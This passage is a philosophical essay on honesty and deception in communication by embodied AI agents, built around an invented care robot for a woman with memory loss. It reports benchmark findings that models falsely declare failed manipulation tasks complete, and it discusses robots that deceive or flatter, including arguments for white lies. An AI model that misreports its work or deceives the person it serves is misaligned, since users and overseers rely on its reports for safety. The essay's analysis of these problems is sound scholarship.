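# Ethical communication between embodied AI agents and people

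## What embodied agents are and how they communicate

An embodied agent is an artificial agent that senses, acts or communicates through a body, which can be physical (a robot) or displayed (an animated character). Examples include household robots, on-screen receptionists and game characters that hold conversations. People take information from an agent's words, and also from its face, its tone, the direction of its head and the speed of its arm. Each of these is a signal, meaning anything about the agent that people read as information, whether or not anyone meant to send it. The ethics of embodied communication concerns which signals an agent may send, when they mislead, and who is responsible for them.

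Definitions of embodied agents differ in what they include. In *Embodied AI Agents*, a paper from Meta's AI research group, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) include avatars, robots and smart glasses, where the wearer supplies the body. They exclude text-only agents on the web, as well as robots that a person steers from a distance, because such robots lack autonomy. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025), a survey, adds self-driving cars. Excluding remotely steered robots makes sense for engineering, but a definition used for ethics has to include them, because the person facing the robot often cannot tell whether software or a distant employee is moving it, and the same machine may switch between the two in an afternoon.

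Robots and animated characters communicate differently. Software draws everything an animated character shows. A robot also has motors that whine, joints that stall and enough mass to knock someone over, and it can hand a person a cup. Such robots are now close to being ordinary purchases. 1X (2026), an American robot maker, announced in April that its California factory had begun full-scale production of NEO, a humanoid for the home, and that it planned to make the first customer deliveries in 2026. The company says buyers reserved the whole first year's output, over 10,000 units, in five days.

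### The channels

Speech carries the most explicit content. Listeners infer from a well-formed answer that the speaker understood the question, has grounds for the answer and will stand by it. Whether those inferences are justified for a robot depends on what gives its words meaning. Fluency also makes a robot seem capable of other tasks. A robot that chats easily about the weather seems able to find the right pill bottle, although the two abilities may depend on different software.

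A voice suggests that a person is speaking. Listeners infer age, sex, mood and social distance from it, even when the voice is artificial. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, describes experiments from the 1990s in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people assigned gender to synthesised speech.

People infer a robot's abilities and risks from its appearance. Hands suggest that it can grasp, ears suggest that it can hear, and a small round body suggests that it is harmless. The robot NEO has a soft body in a knitted suit, which is meant to make contact with people safer, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. Its gentle appearance is accurate to that extent, but it doesn't reflect the robot's strength. NEO can lift up to 154 pounds (about 70 kilograms), according to SlashGear's *Yes, The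 Neo Robot Is Real*.

For many machines, the direction of the head or eyes doesn't show what they can observe. People may misjudge this because they follow gaze to learn what someone is attending to, and tend to assume that anything outside it goes unobserved. NEO has two small dots for eyes and fish-eye cameras with a wide view, so it may still see the sofa when its head is turned towards the window. An animated character's eyes may not be connected to a camera at all.

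People point to identify an object and nod to show a speaker that they are following. Fung and colleagues describe models that generate facial and body motion in response to a user's voice and image. These models were developed on more than 4,000 hours of recorded conversation between pairs of people. Their nods resemble a listener's because people nod when they listen, so the resemblance is not evidence that the system has understood what the user said.

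A robot's movement indicates its goal and, less reliably, its frame of mind. Roboticists call motion legible when observers can correctly infer the goal early on, as when an arm heads straight for one of two cups. Observers also read slowness as care and jerkiness as doubt, though the cause may be a weak motor.

Designers deliberately use displays of emotion, such as a smile, a drooping head or a warm glow, to suggest that an agent has an inner state and an attitude towards the person watching. These displays do not establish whether anything inside the machine corresponds to them. Fung and colleagues name AI therapy as one of the most common applications of virtual agents, and they describe androids whose motors drive facial expressions and lip movements.

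### Anthropomorphism and the social-actor finding

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. The best-known research in the field suggests that reminding people that a machine is not human would not stop them from treating it as if it were. In the early 1990s, Nass and his colleagues proposed that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to machines automatically, without believing that the machines are human.

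The founding experiment, described in Heyselaar's *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, told every participant that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Participants then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. People are usually kinder about someone's performance to that person's face, and the original participants treated the computer the same way, giving it an average rating of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen agents in online health programmes, reports related studies in which users preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer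 assigned to their own colour team.

Heyselaar then repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants instead of the original 20 and found no effect, with both groups averaging 5.7. She suspects that the original effect depended on novelty and will fade for chatbots and robots as it did for desktops. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* takes the same result to mean that the threshold has risen, so a bare text box no longer triggers social behaviour but a richer agent still can. An experiment on plain desktops cannot show which interpretation is right, nor can it rule out that the 1994 result was a fluke, since there were only ten people per condition. Heyselaar also notes that participants today may assume that all computers share data, so both groups may have been polite. She cites mixed findings on robots. People responded socially to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but a 2021 robot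 study found no such effect.

Whether people respond socially to machines mindlessly or consciously matters more for ethics than whether the desktop result holds up. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people respond to robot abuse, describes Matthew Lombard and Kun Xu's proposal that both happen: strong humanlike cues set off "mindless" responses, while with weak cues people consciously project human qualities. If that is right, people will respond mindlessly to a talking robot with a face, and knowing that it is a machine will give them limited protection. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that people in the early experiments responded socially to computers even while denying that computers deserved it. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) lists the need for social contact among the causes of anthropomorphism, because people who lack company find it in objects.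 This is relevant to care robots, since many of their customers will live alone.

### How a robot turns camera images into words and actions

People interpret a robot's communication channels together, as they would a person's, and expect one mind to be coordinating them, but current designs do not work that way. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a system of two models. An "orchestrator" handles the dialogue with the user, processes feedback from the surroundings, breaks the task into steps and detects when each step has succeeded. An "action model" receives each step as a sentence, together with what the robot perceives, and produces the movements. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model divides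 this step into segments lasting a few seconds, and it may write out a motion in words ("move the gripper to the left") before making it.

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a successor family in July that keeps the division between reasoning and movement. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a reasoning model that chats with people and plans, then hands the movement to a separate action model. Because different models handle speech and movement, what the robot says can differ from what it does at several points.

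A robot may complete a task without relying on the instruction it was given. *LangForce* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained an action model on camera images without the instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received the instructions. The scenes resembled the training data so closely that the model could infer the task from the images. Someone who asks a robot for a cup and receives it may therefore think the robot understood the request, even if the request had almost no effect on what it did.

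A robot can also write a correct plan and then make the wrong movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that writes that it will pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the movements. Google DeepMind presents this kind of written reasoning as a way for people to predict what a robot will do next, but this works only to the extent that the robot's movements match its text.

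The widest gap is between what happened and what the agent reports. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 30 manipulation tasks with simulated robot arms. Claude declared the task complete at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and GPT did so in 70.9%. Of all completion claims, 26.0% of Claude's and 21.8% of GPT's were false. A fresh model shown only the final images the agent had received spotted 70.2% and 80.9% of these false claims, respectively, so the agents often already had evidence that they had failed. They made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. These were hard tasks in simulation, and the rates may not apply to a physical robot doing simple chores. But *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) also reports agents that wrongly claimed success, on simple household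 tasks in a simulated kitchen and living room.

### What a body adds

A text chatbot can already flatter, invent facts and pass for a person. Having a body changes these problems partly because the agent shares a room with its listener, who can fall if the agent wrongly says the floor is clear. *HEAL* (2025), a study of hallucination (output with no basis in the evidence) in embodied agents, gives the example of a robot that tries to press buttons on a bare wall because its instructions mention buttons.

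A home robot also senses continuously. Its cameras and microphones take in whatever happens near it, whereas a chatbot receives what its user types. SlashGear mentions, as a selling point, that NEO can remember where its owner left the keys. The same memory could also record who visited and who cried. 1X promises to blur people in the images that its remote staff see, but Smartmania points out that letters on a table would still be visible.

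An embodied agent can also send signals that nobody chose, such as a pause before it replies. Bai and colleagues measured 4,067 responses from three frontier models and, to approximate the slower ones, added an eight-second delay to every simulated reply, during which the robot held its pose. Conversational systems may well be faster. But if a widow asks about her husband and the robot stands motionless for eight seconds, she will read a meaning into the silence that no designer intended.

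Some people near an embodied agent never agreed to the conversation. The owner of a home robot can read the terms and mark certain rooms as off limits, but a visiting nurse or grandchild walks into range of the microphones without having had the chance to do either. They may also assume the robot is off because its head is turned away or its screen is dark.

### Who owes the honesty

Several parties could bear a duty of honesty when an embodied agent talks with someone. The maker chooses the agent's face, voice and training, and is best placed to know how often the system errs. The deployer, perhaps a care company or a family, knows details of the person's life, such as who has died, who visits and what she has agreed to. A remote operator clearly has the duty while connected, because lying through a robot's loudspeaker is still lying.

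It is hard to say whether an embodied agent can itself bear a duty. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* recounts an early definition by Katashi Nagao and Akikazu Takeuchi, on which a social agent is any system capable of social interaction with humans, and an autonomous one controls itself and makes its own decisions. Many current robots arguably qualify. But to bear a duty, an agent must also be able to treat the duty as a reason for acting, and others must be able to hold it to account through blame, penalty or a demand for repair. It is disputed whether any present system can treat a duty as a reason. Holding a robot to account is also difficult, because it has no money and loses nothing by apologising. Assigning the duty to the robot alone would mostly benefit the people who built and deployed it.

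The language model composed the sentence on the spot, and neither the maker nor the care company saw it in advance. This excuses them less than it seems to, because a maker that has measured how often its robot wrongly announces success can foresee that some announcements will be false, though not which ones. That is enough to give the maker a duty to add a check or to have the robot say "I think so".

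Communication norms can apply to agents that may have no intentions, odd as this is. They can work like the norm that a station clock ought to show the right time, which describes how the clock should be and creates duties for whoever maintains it, though nobody thinks the clock itself has a duty. Similarly, the rule "The robot must not tell her that she took her pills unless the dispenser's record shows it" does not refer to beliefs or intentions, and an inspector could test it against the logs. It requires the maker to build the check, the deployer to connect the dispenser, and the operator not to override the check.

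Some concepts from the ethics of human communication don't fully apply to robots. Most accounts of lying require an intention, so the term either doesn't apply or applies to a person responsible for the robot. Deception, defined as causing a false belief, applies more easily, though philosophers dispute whether it also requires an intention. Even if a norm of this kind is only a product specification described in moral terms, as a sceptic might argue, people still rely on what the robot tells them, and the specification still has to identify who must meet it.

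### A care robot and six remarks

An invented case will test the norms. A care robot lives with a woman who has mild memory loss. It has arms, cameras, a pleasant voice and a face that can look happy or sad. A care company leases it from the maker, whose staff can connect remotely, and a nurse visits. The woman runs her own household and on most days remembers what the robot told her the day before. She says six things to it:

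- "Pass me the blue one." There is more than one blue thing in the room.
- "Is my husband coming?" He has died.
- "Did I take my pills?" The robot did not have her in view all morning.
- "Is anyone watching me?" She might mean the robot, a person at the company or somebody at the window.
- "Will you miss me?"
- "Don't tell the nurse I fell." The nurse plans her care on the assumption that she would hear about a fall.

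## What makes a robot's words meaningful

"Pass me the blue one" is a grammatical English sentence, but a robot can't tell from the words alone which object to pick up. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022), a philosophical paper on norms for chatbots, assesses utterances by three sets of criteria. Syntactic criteria concern grammatical form. Semantic criteria concern literal meaning, and a grammatical sentence can fail them, as Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" does. Pragmatic criteria concern what a speaker conveys by using a sentence in a particular context. The literal meaning of the request narrows the search to blue things. To identify the right one, the robot also has to consider what is in the room and what it and the speaker have been doing.

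A robot could produce faultless sentences without communicating. Communication requires that the words connect to things in the world, that both parties have some way to check that they connect them to the same things, and that what each says serves their shared goal. Whether anyone must also take responsibility for the words is more contested.

### Connecting words with things

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains it with his example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings, never the things they stand for. Early AI programs avoided this problem because programmers supplied the connection. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1968, obeyed orders such as "Pick up a big red block",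 but Winograd had specified by hand which features of its virtual world "red" and "block" referred to.

Language models learn mostly from text, so they seem to be in the position of the dictionary reader. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts have meaning only for the castaways. Bender and Koller expected it to be exposed when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, which suggests that good conversation can't settle whether their words have meaning.

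Others think text carries more meaning than the octopus story suggests. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's argument that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn many of those relations from text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people had already put the meaning into the text.

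A robot with cameras and hands appears to have a connection to the world that a text-only model lacks. Harnad proposed grounding symbols by tying them to sensory representations, and *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) notes that putting a language program in a robot lets researchers test its grounding against physical reality. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking the word "cup" to an image of a cup only links one internal representation to another, and something still has to make the image represent the cup. They argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer. Instead, the system needs the right causal and historical relation to the world, which they think training on human feedback can give even to a text-only model. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such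 grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models can learn the link between words and things. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models input that represented an environment alongside language. When something appeared in the environment, the models became better at predicting the word for it, and co-occurrence alone could not fully explain the improvement. Similar trends appeared with dialogue about images. These results are evidence of a connection inside the model, but they don't show that a robot using the model would reach for the right cup.

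For a home robot, the practical question is whether the word "blue" affects what the arm does. It may not, since the action model in the tabletop experiment did nearly as well without instructions. A maker can check by setting out two cups, changing only the colour word and seeing whether the arm goes to the other cup. A robot's cameras will help it with words like "blue" but very little with words like "husband". Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that a full grasp of "red" may require senses, though blind people partly understand it, and that moral and mathematical concepts depend much less on perception.

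### Common ground and repair

Even if both parties' words refer to something, they may refer to different things. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used "grounding" in a second sense, for the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood what was said and so make it part of their common ground. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) summarises Clark's view that this takes coordination at several levels at once. The parties need an open channel, recognisable signals, a correct reading of each other's intentions and control of the back and forth. Any of these can fail in a kitchen. The woman may be talking to her sister on the phone, the kettle may drown out a word, the robot may settle on the wrong blue thing, or her "yes" may answer the robot's previous question.

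People usually ground what they say by presenting something and waiting for a sign of acceptance, such as a nod. As we have seen, an agent's nod is poor evidence of understanding. Brennan, whose later work applied the theory to computers, held that people need to be able to seek evidence that the other party has understood them. A robot can give better evidence than a nod by visibly reaching for something. Bansal and colleagues add that an agent may misunderstand a user's stated goal, so both sides need to verify their understanding before any irrevocable action. They were writing about software agents that shop and edit code, but the point also applies to robots, because some physical actions, such as pouring tea, can't be undone.

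Suppose the woman is in her armchair when she says "Pass me the blue one." A blue mug is on the table, a blue vase is on a shelf behind her, and a turquoise cardigan, which the robot's vision software labels green, hangs over a chair. "One" stands in for a noun that nobody has mentioned, so the earlier conversation doesn't help. The robot can see the vase but she can't, and common ground includes only what both of them can see, so she probably doesn't mean the vase. A robot that trusted its own colour labels would also rule out the cardigan and hand her the mug.

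Instead it points to the mug and asks, "The mug?" This is better than "Please clarify", which would leave her to work out what was unclear. She says no, she wants the cardigan, because she is cold. Her answer identifies the object and also corrects the robot's idea of what she calls blue. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the same expression can pick out different things for different speakers, because they perceive and classify things differently, so speakers have to work out a shared use together. The robot says "The blue cardigan", adopting her word for the colour, and holds it out where she can see it. She takes it, which completes the repair. (How a robot should decide when a question is worth the interruption is a separate design problem.)

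The next day the robot can use what it learned. Bansal and colleagues describe research on giving people and AI systems shared memories of past interactions that either can refer to. This woman won't remember the exchange on some days, so the robot may be the only one with the memory, and then it isn't common ground. The robot can safely keep using her word for the cardigan, but it shouldn't say "the one you wanted yesterday" and assume she will know what it means.

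### Grice's maxims in a robot's replies

Even when a reference is clear, the rest of a reply may not be useful. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a cooperative principle, under which speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled it out in four maxims, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend for conversational agents.

The maxim of quantity is to give enough information and not much more. If the woman asks when lunch is, "Half past twelve" is enough, "Later" is too little, and the whole week's menu is too much. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. If she asks whether the oven is off, a tip about roasting chicken is irrelevant, but "I can't see the dial from here" is relevant even though it doesn't settle the question. The maxim of manner is to be clear. "Your glasses are on the left" is unclear when the robot is facing her,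 because its left is her right, and "by the sink" avoids the problem.

The maxim of Quality forbids saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. Similarly, a home robot might say "The nurse comes at three" without access to the nurse's schedule. It would break the maxim even if the nurse did arrive at three. The evidence requirement is easier to apply to a machine than the belief requirement, because a machine may have no beliefs.

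Listeners also draw conclusions by assuming that a speaker is following the maxims. If the woman asks who has phoned this week and the robot says "Your daughter", she will conclude that nobody else did. If the robot has reported only the first of several callers in its log, its answer is true but leads her to a false belief. Breaches of this kind can amount to deception. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that the maxims don't specify how to apply them, because what counts as enough or as relevant depends on the context.

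### Ideals of conversation, and a test at home

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the maxims more content by looking at the aims of different kinds of discourse. Science aims to explain, predict or control, so it depends on evidence, consistency and accuracy, although a textbook may reasonably trade some accuracy for simplicity. They cite Galactica, a language model for science, whose public demonstration Meta withdrew after three days in 2022 because of incorrect and offensive output. Democratic discussion aims at cooperation between people who disagree. Its main ideal is civility, which means communicating respect and tolerance, and it leaves room for claims about needs and identity that people can't check against the facts as they could a measurement. Creative conversation aims at originality, which can justify relaxing the demand for truth, so a story may open with "The moon is made of cheese"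 even though the claim would be a mistake in an astronomy lesson.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel limit their account to written English and leave spoken traditions to later research. Talk at home keeps changing purpose, which makes the account harder to apply than the change from text to speech does. The woman may interrupt the robot's story to ask whether that was the doorbell, and she needs a true answer at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect actual conversations to cross the boundaries they draw. The robot would have to make clear, perhaps by changing its voice, when it has stopped telling the story.

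The classification of utterances drawn from J. L. Austin and John Searle's speech act theory is easier to apply at home. Each kind of utterance has its own test of success.

| Kind of utterance | Test in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Example from a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | It corresponds to how things are | "It's raining." |
| Directive | It suits an end that the listener has reason to pursue | "Sit down before you take your shoes off." |
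| Expressive | The speaker is capable of the state it expresses | "I'm so glad you're up." |
| Performative | Saying it changes the facts, which takes authority | "The kitchen is now off limits." |
| Commissive | The speaker keeps the commitment | "I'll wake you at seven." |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of the last three kinds from a chatbot, which may have no feelings to express, usually lacks authority, and may have neither the memory nor the means to keep a promise. A body makes promises more defensible, because a robot with a clock and arms can wake someone at seven. Searle held that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act, and *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this condition to agents whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. If the care company has scheduled a software update for six, the robot shouldn't promise to wake her at seven, and only the company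 can make sure the robot has the update schedule.

A body makes the problem with performatives worse, because a robot with no more authority than a chatbot to declare the kitchen closed can still physically block the doorway. A developer can filter expressives such as "I'm glad" out of a chatbot's text, but a robot can convey the same thing by smiling. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat gesture and tone as context that helps give words their meaning, but on a robot they may be the whole message.

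Their scheme also mostly covers exchanges between two parties, but a home often has more. The robot might remind the woman, truthfully, briefly and clearly, that her incontinence pads have arrived while a neighbour is having coffee with her. The reminder would follow all four maxims and still be the wrong thing to say. The maxims and the tests for kinds of utterance therefore apply reasonably well to a home robot, but the three ideals of discourse offer little guidance.

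### Norms that depend on the relationship

The robot's relationship to the woman may be a better guide than the subject they are discussing. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues start from the idea that people expect each kind of relationship to serve certain functions. These are care (helping without expecting anything in return), transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy and mating.

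The evidence for this comes from relationships between people. In earlier research, a representative sample of Americans judged that siblings should show strong care, with little exchange or hierarchy and no sexual interest. Such profiles predicted how other people would judge particular acts. Ignoring someone's emotional needs seemed worse where people expected more care, as between friends, and refusing a reasonable order seemed worse where they expected more hierarchy, as between boss and employee. The profiles predicted these judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

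Whether people transfer these expectations to machines is unknown. Reinecke and Earp propose asking people to rate the norms for AI systems in different roles, then testing whether the ratings predict how others judge an AI's behaviour, but they report no results. They also give two reasons the transfer might fail. Care can't go both ways if AI systems have no needs, as they assume, and an exchange with an AI system involves the company behind it as a third party.

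Still, the idea explains some differences that the maxims don't. A tutor may hold back an answer so that a pupil can work it out, but a carer shouldn't do that when someone asks where the fuse box is. Customers discount a salesperson's praise of a product because they know the salesperson wants to sell it. The care robot could easily end up as both carer and salesperson. If it recommends the company's more expensive plan, the woman will probably take this as a carer's advice and won't discount it. Surveys could show how common that reaction is, but the company already knows it supplied the robot as a carer, so it should hold the robot to a carer's norms or have it say plainly when it is selling something.

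### Whether a machine can assert anything

Suppose the robot says "The back door is locked" when the door is open. If the robot made an assertion, it broke a norm that applies to speakers. If it didn't, perhaps the company made the assertion through it, or perhaps nobody did and the woman was relying on a faulty instrument.

Many philosophers deny that current AI systems can make assertions, partly because assertion seems to require intentions. On Grice's account, which Williams and Bayne review, the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Ants that happened to trace a true sentence in the sand would not be asserting it, because they would have no such intentions.

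The other main reason is accountability. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. They accept that some fine-tuned models may meet the first condition. As Williams and Bayne explain the view, sanction requires that others track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Current models fail the last requirement. Butlin and Viebahn compare them to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people have pressed a button to report an error. The reports change the thermometer's readings but don't punish it. A body doesn't change this much, because if the woman sends the robot back, the company bears the loss.

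If these philosophers are right, the robot can't lie, and its honesty norms are only duties for the people responsible for it, like the norm for the station clock. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that machine speech could be called "quasi-assertion", and that arguments about what counts as assertion don't by themselves show that people learn from quasi-assertion differently. Passengers go to the gate whether an employee or a computer makes the airport announcement, and the paper quotes the question of why only the employee's announcement should be an assertion.

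Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but holds that people can learn from them through a kind of make-believe. This seems a poor fit for the care robot. Someone who asks it whether her back door is locked isn't engaging in make-believe, and on a bad day she may not be able to keep track of what is pretence.

A second view is that the machine speaks as a proxy, and law or convention assigns responsibility for what it says. Philip Nickel proposed this in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. On this view, when a company's robot says "The back door is locked", the company is making the claim, so it needs adequate grounds for it and has to correct it when it is wrong.

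Williams and Bayne raise two objections to the proxy view. The first is that it is often unclear whose proxy a general-purpose chatbot is. This is less of a problem for a leased care robot, which the company has placed in the home to speak to its client. The second objection is harder to answer. A system that composes its own sentences isn't like a proxy that reads from a script, but a proxy with discretion to speak for someone seems to need capacities that machines may lack. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that we can't make sense of conversations with chatbots unless we attribute commitments to the chatbots themselves. If the robot says the door is locked and then says it is open, the woman will think that the robot has contradicted itself, not that the company has. I think these objections count against the proxy view as a description of what the machine is doing, but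 not against making the company answerable.

Few theorists hold that current systems are full asserters. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that a less human-centred theory of assertion could include them, but Williams and Bayne doubt this and call chatbots "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day, and who is partway to asserting that she went to the zoo. Chatbots defend and explain what they say, and often retract it when challenged. Williams and Bayne also cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in two models' internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

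Newer evidence is mixed. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 language models on sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it", which are odd because asserting the first half implies believing it. The models largely recognised the oddity and followed a norm of assertion when speaking, but when listening they didn't use that norm to judge what others said and appeared to rely on a remembered rule. This fits the label "proto-asserter" better than "full asserter". If the label is right, honesty norms apply to the robot's own conduct to some degree, and its makers should train it to give the grounds for its claims and withdraw its mistakes. Someone else is still responsible for the damage it causes, as a parent is for a toddler.

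These views disagree about who is speaking, but none of them makes it acceptable for the robot to tell the woman, without evidence, that the door is locked. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes a norm that doesn't require settling that dispute. In high-stakes matters, he argues, a machine should give a flat yes or no only on grounds that an auditor can check and the people relying on the answer can challenge. Otherwise it should answer "undetermined". The institutions that set the standard of evidence, not the machine, have to defend it. He has public questions in mind, such as whether a minister is corrupt, but whether a back door is locked can also be a high-stakes matter for someone who lives alone. The robot could say "locked" or "open" when a working door sensor, for which the company would be accountable, supports that answer. Otherwise it could say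 that it can't tell.

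## Lying and deception in what a robot says

If the robot says the back door is locked when it is open, the woman can't tell from the sentence whether the robot has a faulty sensor, was guessing, or says whatever keeps her calm. She would want to know, because a faulty sensor needs repair, but a robot that says whatever keeps her calm would also tell her the oven is off when it is on.

*Reasoning About Deceit*, by the computer scientist Bridewell and the philosopher Isaac, distinguishes several kinds of deceptive speech using the example of a car salesman who says the wheels are in great condition. He is lying if he thinks they are in poor condition, and bullshitting if he has no idea. In philosophy, bullshitting means speaking without caring whether one's words are true. If the wheels are fine and he mentions them to keep the buyer from noticing other problems with the car, he is paltering,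 or misleading with a true statement. Flattery is often a form of bullshitting. Danaher's philosophical guide to robotic deception, *Robot Betrayal* (2020), describes Isaac and Bridewell's term "pandering" as bullshitting to flatter a particular audience.

When a care robot tells a woman, "You're walking much better this week," the sentence is like a lie if the robot's measurements show her walking getting worse, and it is bullshit if the robot has no measurements. It is paltering if her pace has improved but her balance has deteriorated, and the robot mentions only the pace. It is pandering if the robot says it because she responds well to praise. An engineer can check some of this in a robot more easily than a buyer can in a salesman, because the logs may show what data the system had when it spoke, though they are less likely to show why it mentioned her pace and left out her balance.

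### Standing norms and ulterior motives

Bridewell and Isaac argue that a speaker deceives when some further goal, an ulterior motive, outranks the standing norms of conversation, such as Grice's maxims and politeness. These norms can conflict, so a speaker ranks them and tries to satisfy as many as possible. A salesman, for example, deceives when he puts selling the car above being truthful. A false statement without an ulterior motive is a mistake or a misunderstanding, which the parties can usually clear up by talking. This account covers paltering (misleading someone with true statements), which a definition based on falsehood would miss. It also doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is only one possible ulterior motive.

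The account has a problem with polite lies. Bridewell and Isaac imagine a friend who praises someone's terrible singing because the friend ranks politeness above strict truthfulness. But politeness is a standing norm, so by their definition the friend has no ulterior motive and hasn't deceived anyone. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac used a wider definition that counts any act intended to misdirect or to induce a false belief as deception, including insincere compliments. The wider definition is safer for robots. Under the narrow one, a programmer could add "keep the client calm" to the list of standing norms, and the robot's comforting falsehoods would no longer count as deception.

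In the same interview, the two argued that robots should sometimes deceive. If a murderer asks a robot where his intended victim is, the robot can only stay silent unless it is able to lie and send him the wrong way. They also defended everyday deceptions, such as praising a colleague's haircut or tripling a time estimate to leave room for problems. In Isaac's reading of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills the crew because nobody programmed it to keep a secret properly. To deceive well, they said, a robot has to represent other people's beliefs and goals, the standing norms, and the motives that can override those norms. It needs the same abilities to recognise when someone is deceiving it.

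These examples support less than they seem to. In the murderer case, the robot deceives an outsider to protect someone, which doesn't show that it may mislead the person it serves. Praise for a haircut is a convention that most adults recognize, and little depends on it. Bridewell answers the fear of lying robots by saying that nobody has to believe what they hear, because listeners can weigh the source and the content. But the woman with memory loss often asks the robot because she can't check for herself. Isaac also expects people to feel closer to robots that tell white lies. That closeness might help people and robots work together, but it would also help the care company keep a customer.

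### Danaher's definition and three forms of deception

Danaher builds on this account but finds it too narrow, because it concentrates on speech and robots can also mislead through appearance and movement. On his definition, robotic deception has three conditions:

- The robot uses a signal, such as a speech act or a humanlike cue.
- It does so in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, most often because the signal is false or misleading.
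- This serves an ulterior end that belongs to the robot or to some third party.

Danaher then divides deception by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when the robot falsely says that the nurse has cancelled. In superficial state deception, a signal suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, as when it complains of a sore back. In hidden state deception, a signal conceals a capacity or state that the robot has, as when it turns its head away and keeps recording. He argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all and that hidden state deception can amount to betrayal. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of experiments in human-robot interaction, reports the researcher Henrik Sætra's objection that the two forms are hard to separate because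 people infer hidden states from superficial ones. For example, a robot's smile suggests goodwill, which helps to hide that it is recording for advertisers.

Most deception in what a robot says is external state deception, which Danaher considers philosophically ordinary. If it would be wrong for a human to deceive someone about a fact, it is wrong for a robot too, and if a human may do it, Danaher sees no clear reason to hold the robot to a different standard. He adds a test that matters more for robots, which is to check whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He names it after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man to send.

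That question gives a reason to doubt that the standards should be equal. A human carer who tells a white lie decides to do so once, for a person she knows. A company that configures its robots to tell the same lie decides for every client at once, including some it has never assessed, and it may do so to cut staff costs rather than out of kindness.

### Deception that nobody planned

Many philosophical accounts require a deceiver to intend to cause a false belief. Danaher points out that this fits robots badly, because one of the things they allegedly deceive people about is whether they have intentions. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Amanda and Noel Sharkey focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver, and argue that deception can occur without any intention. They consider deception wrong when it harms individuals or society.

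Suppose the woman asks the robot to turn off the oven. Its hand slips on the dial, the oven stays on, and the robot says, "The oven is off." Nobody planned for the robot to say something false, but the tests on simulated robot arms showed that current models often report success after failing.

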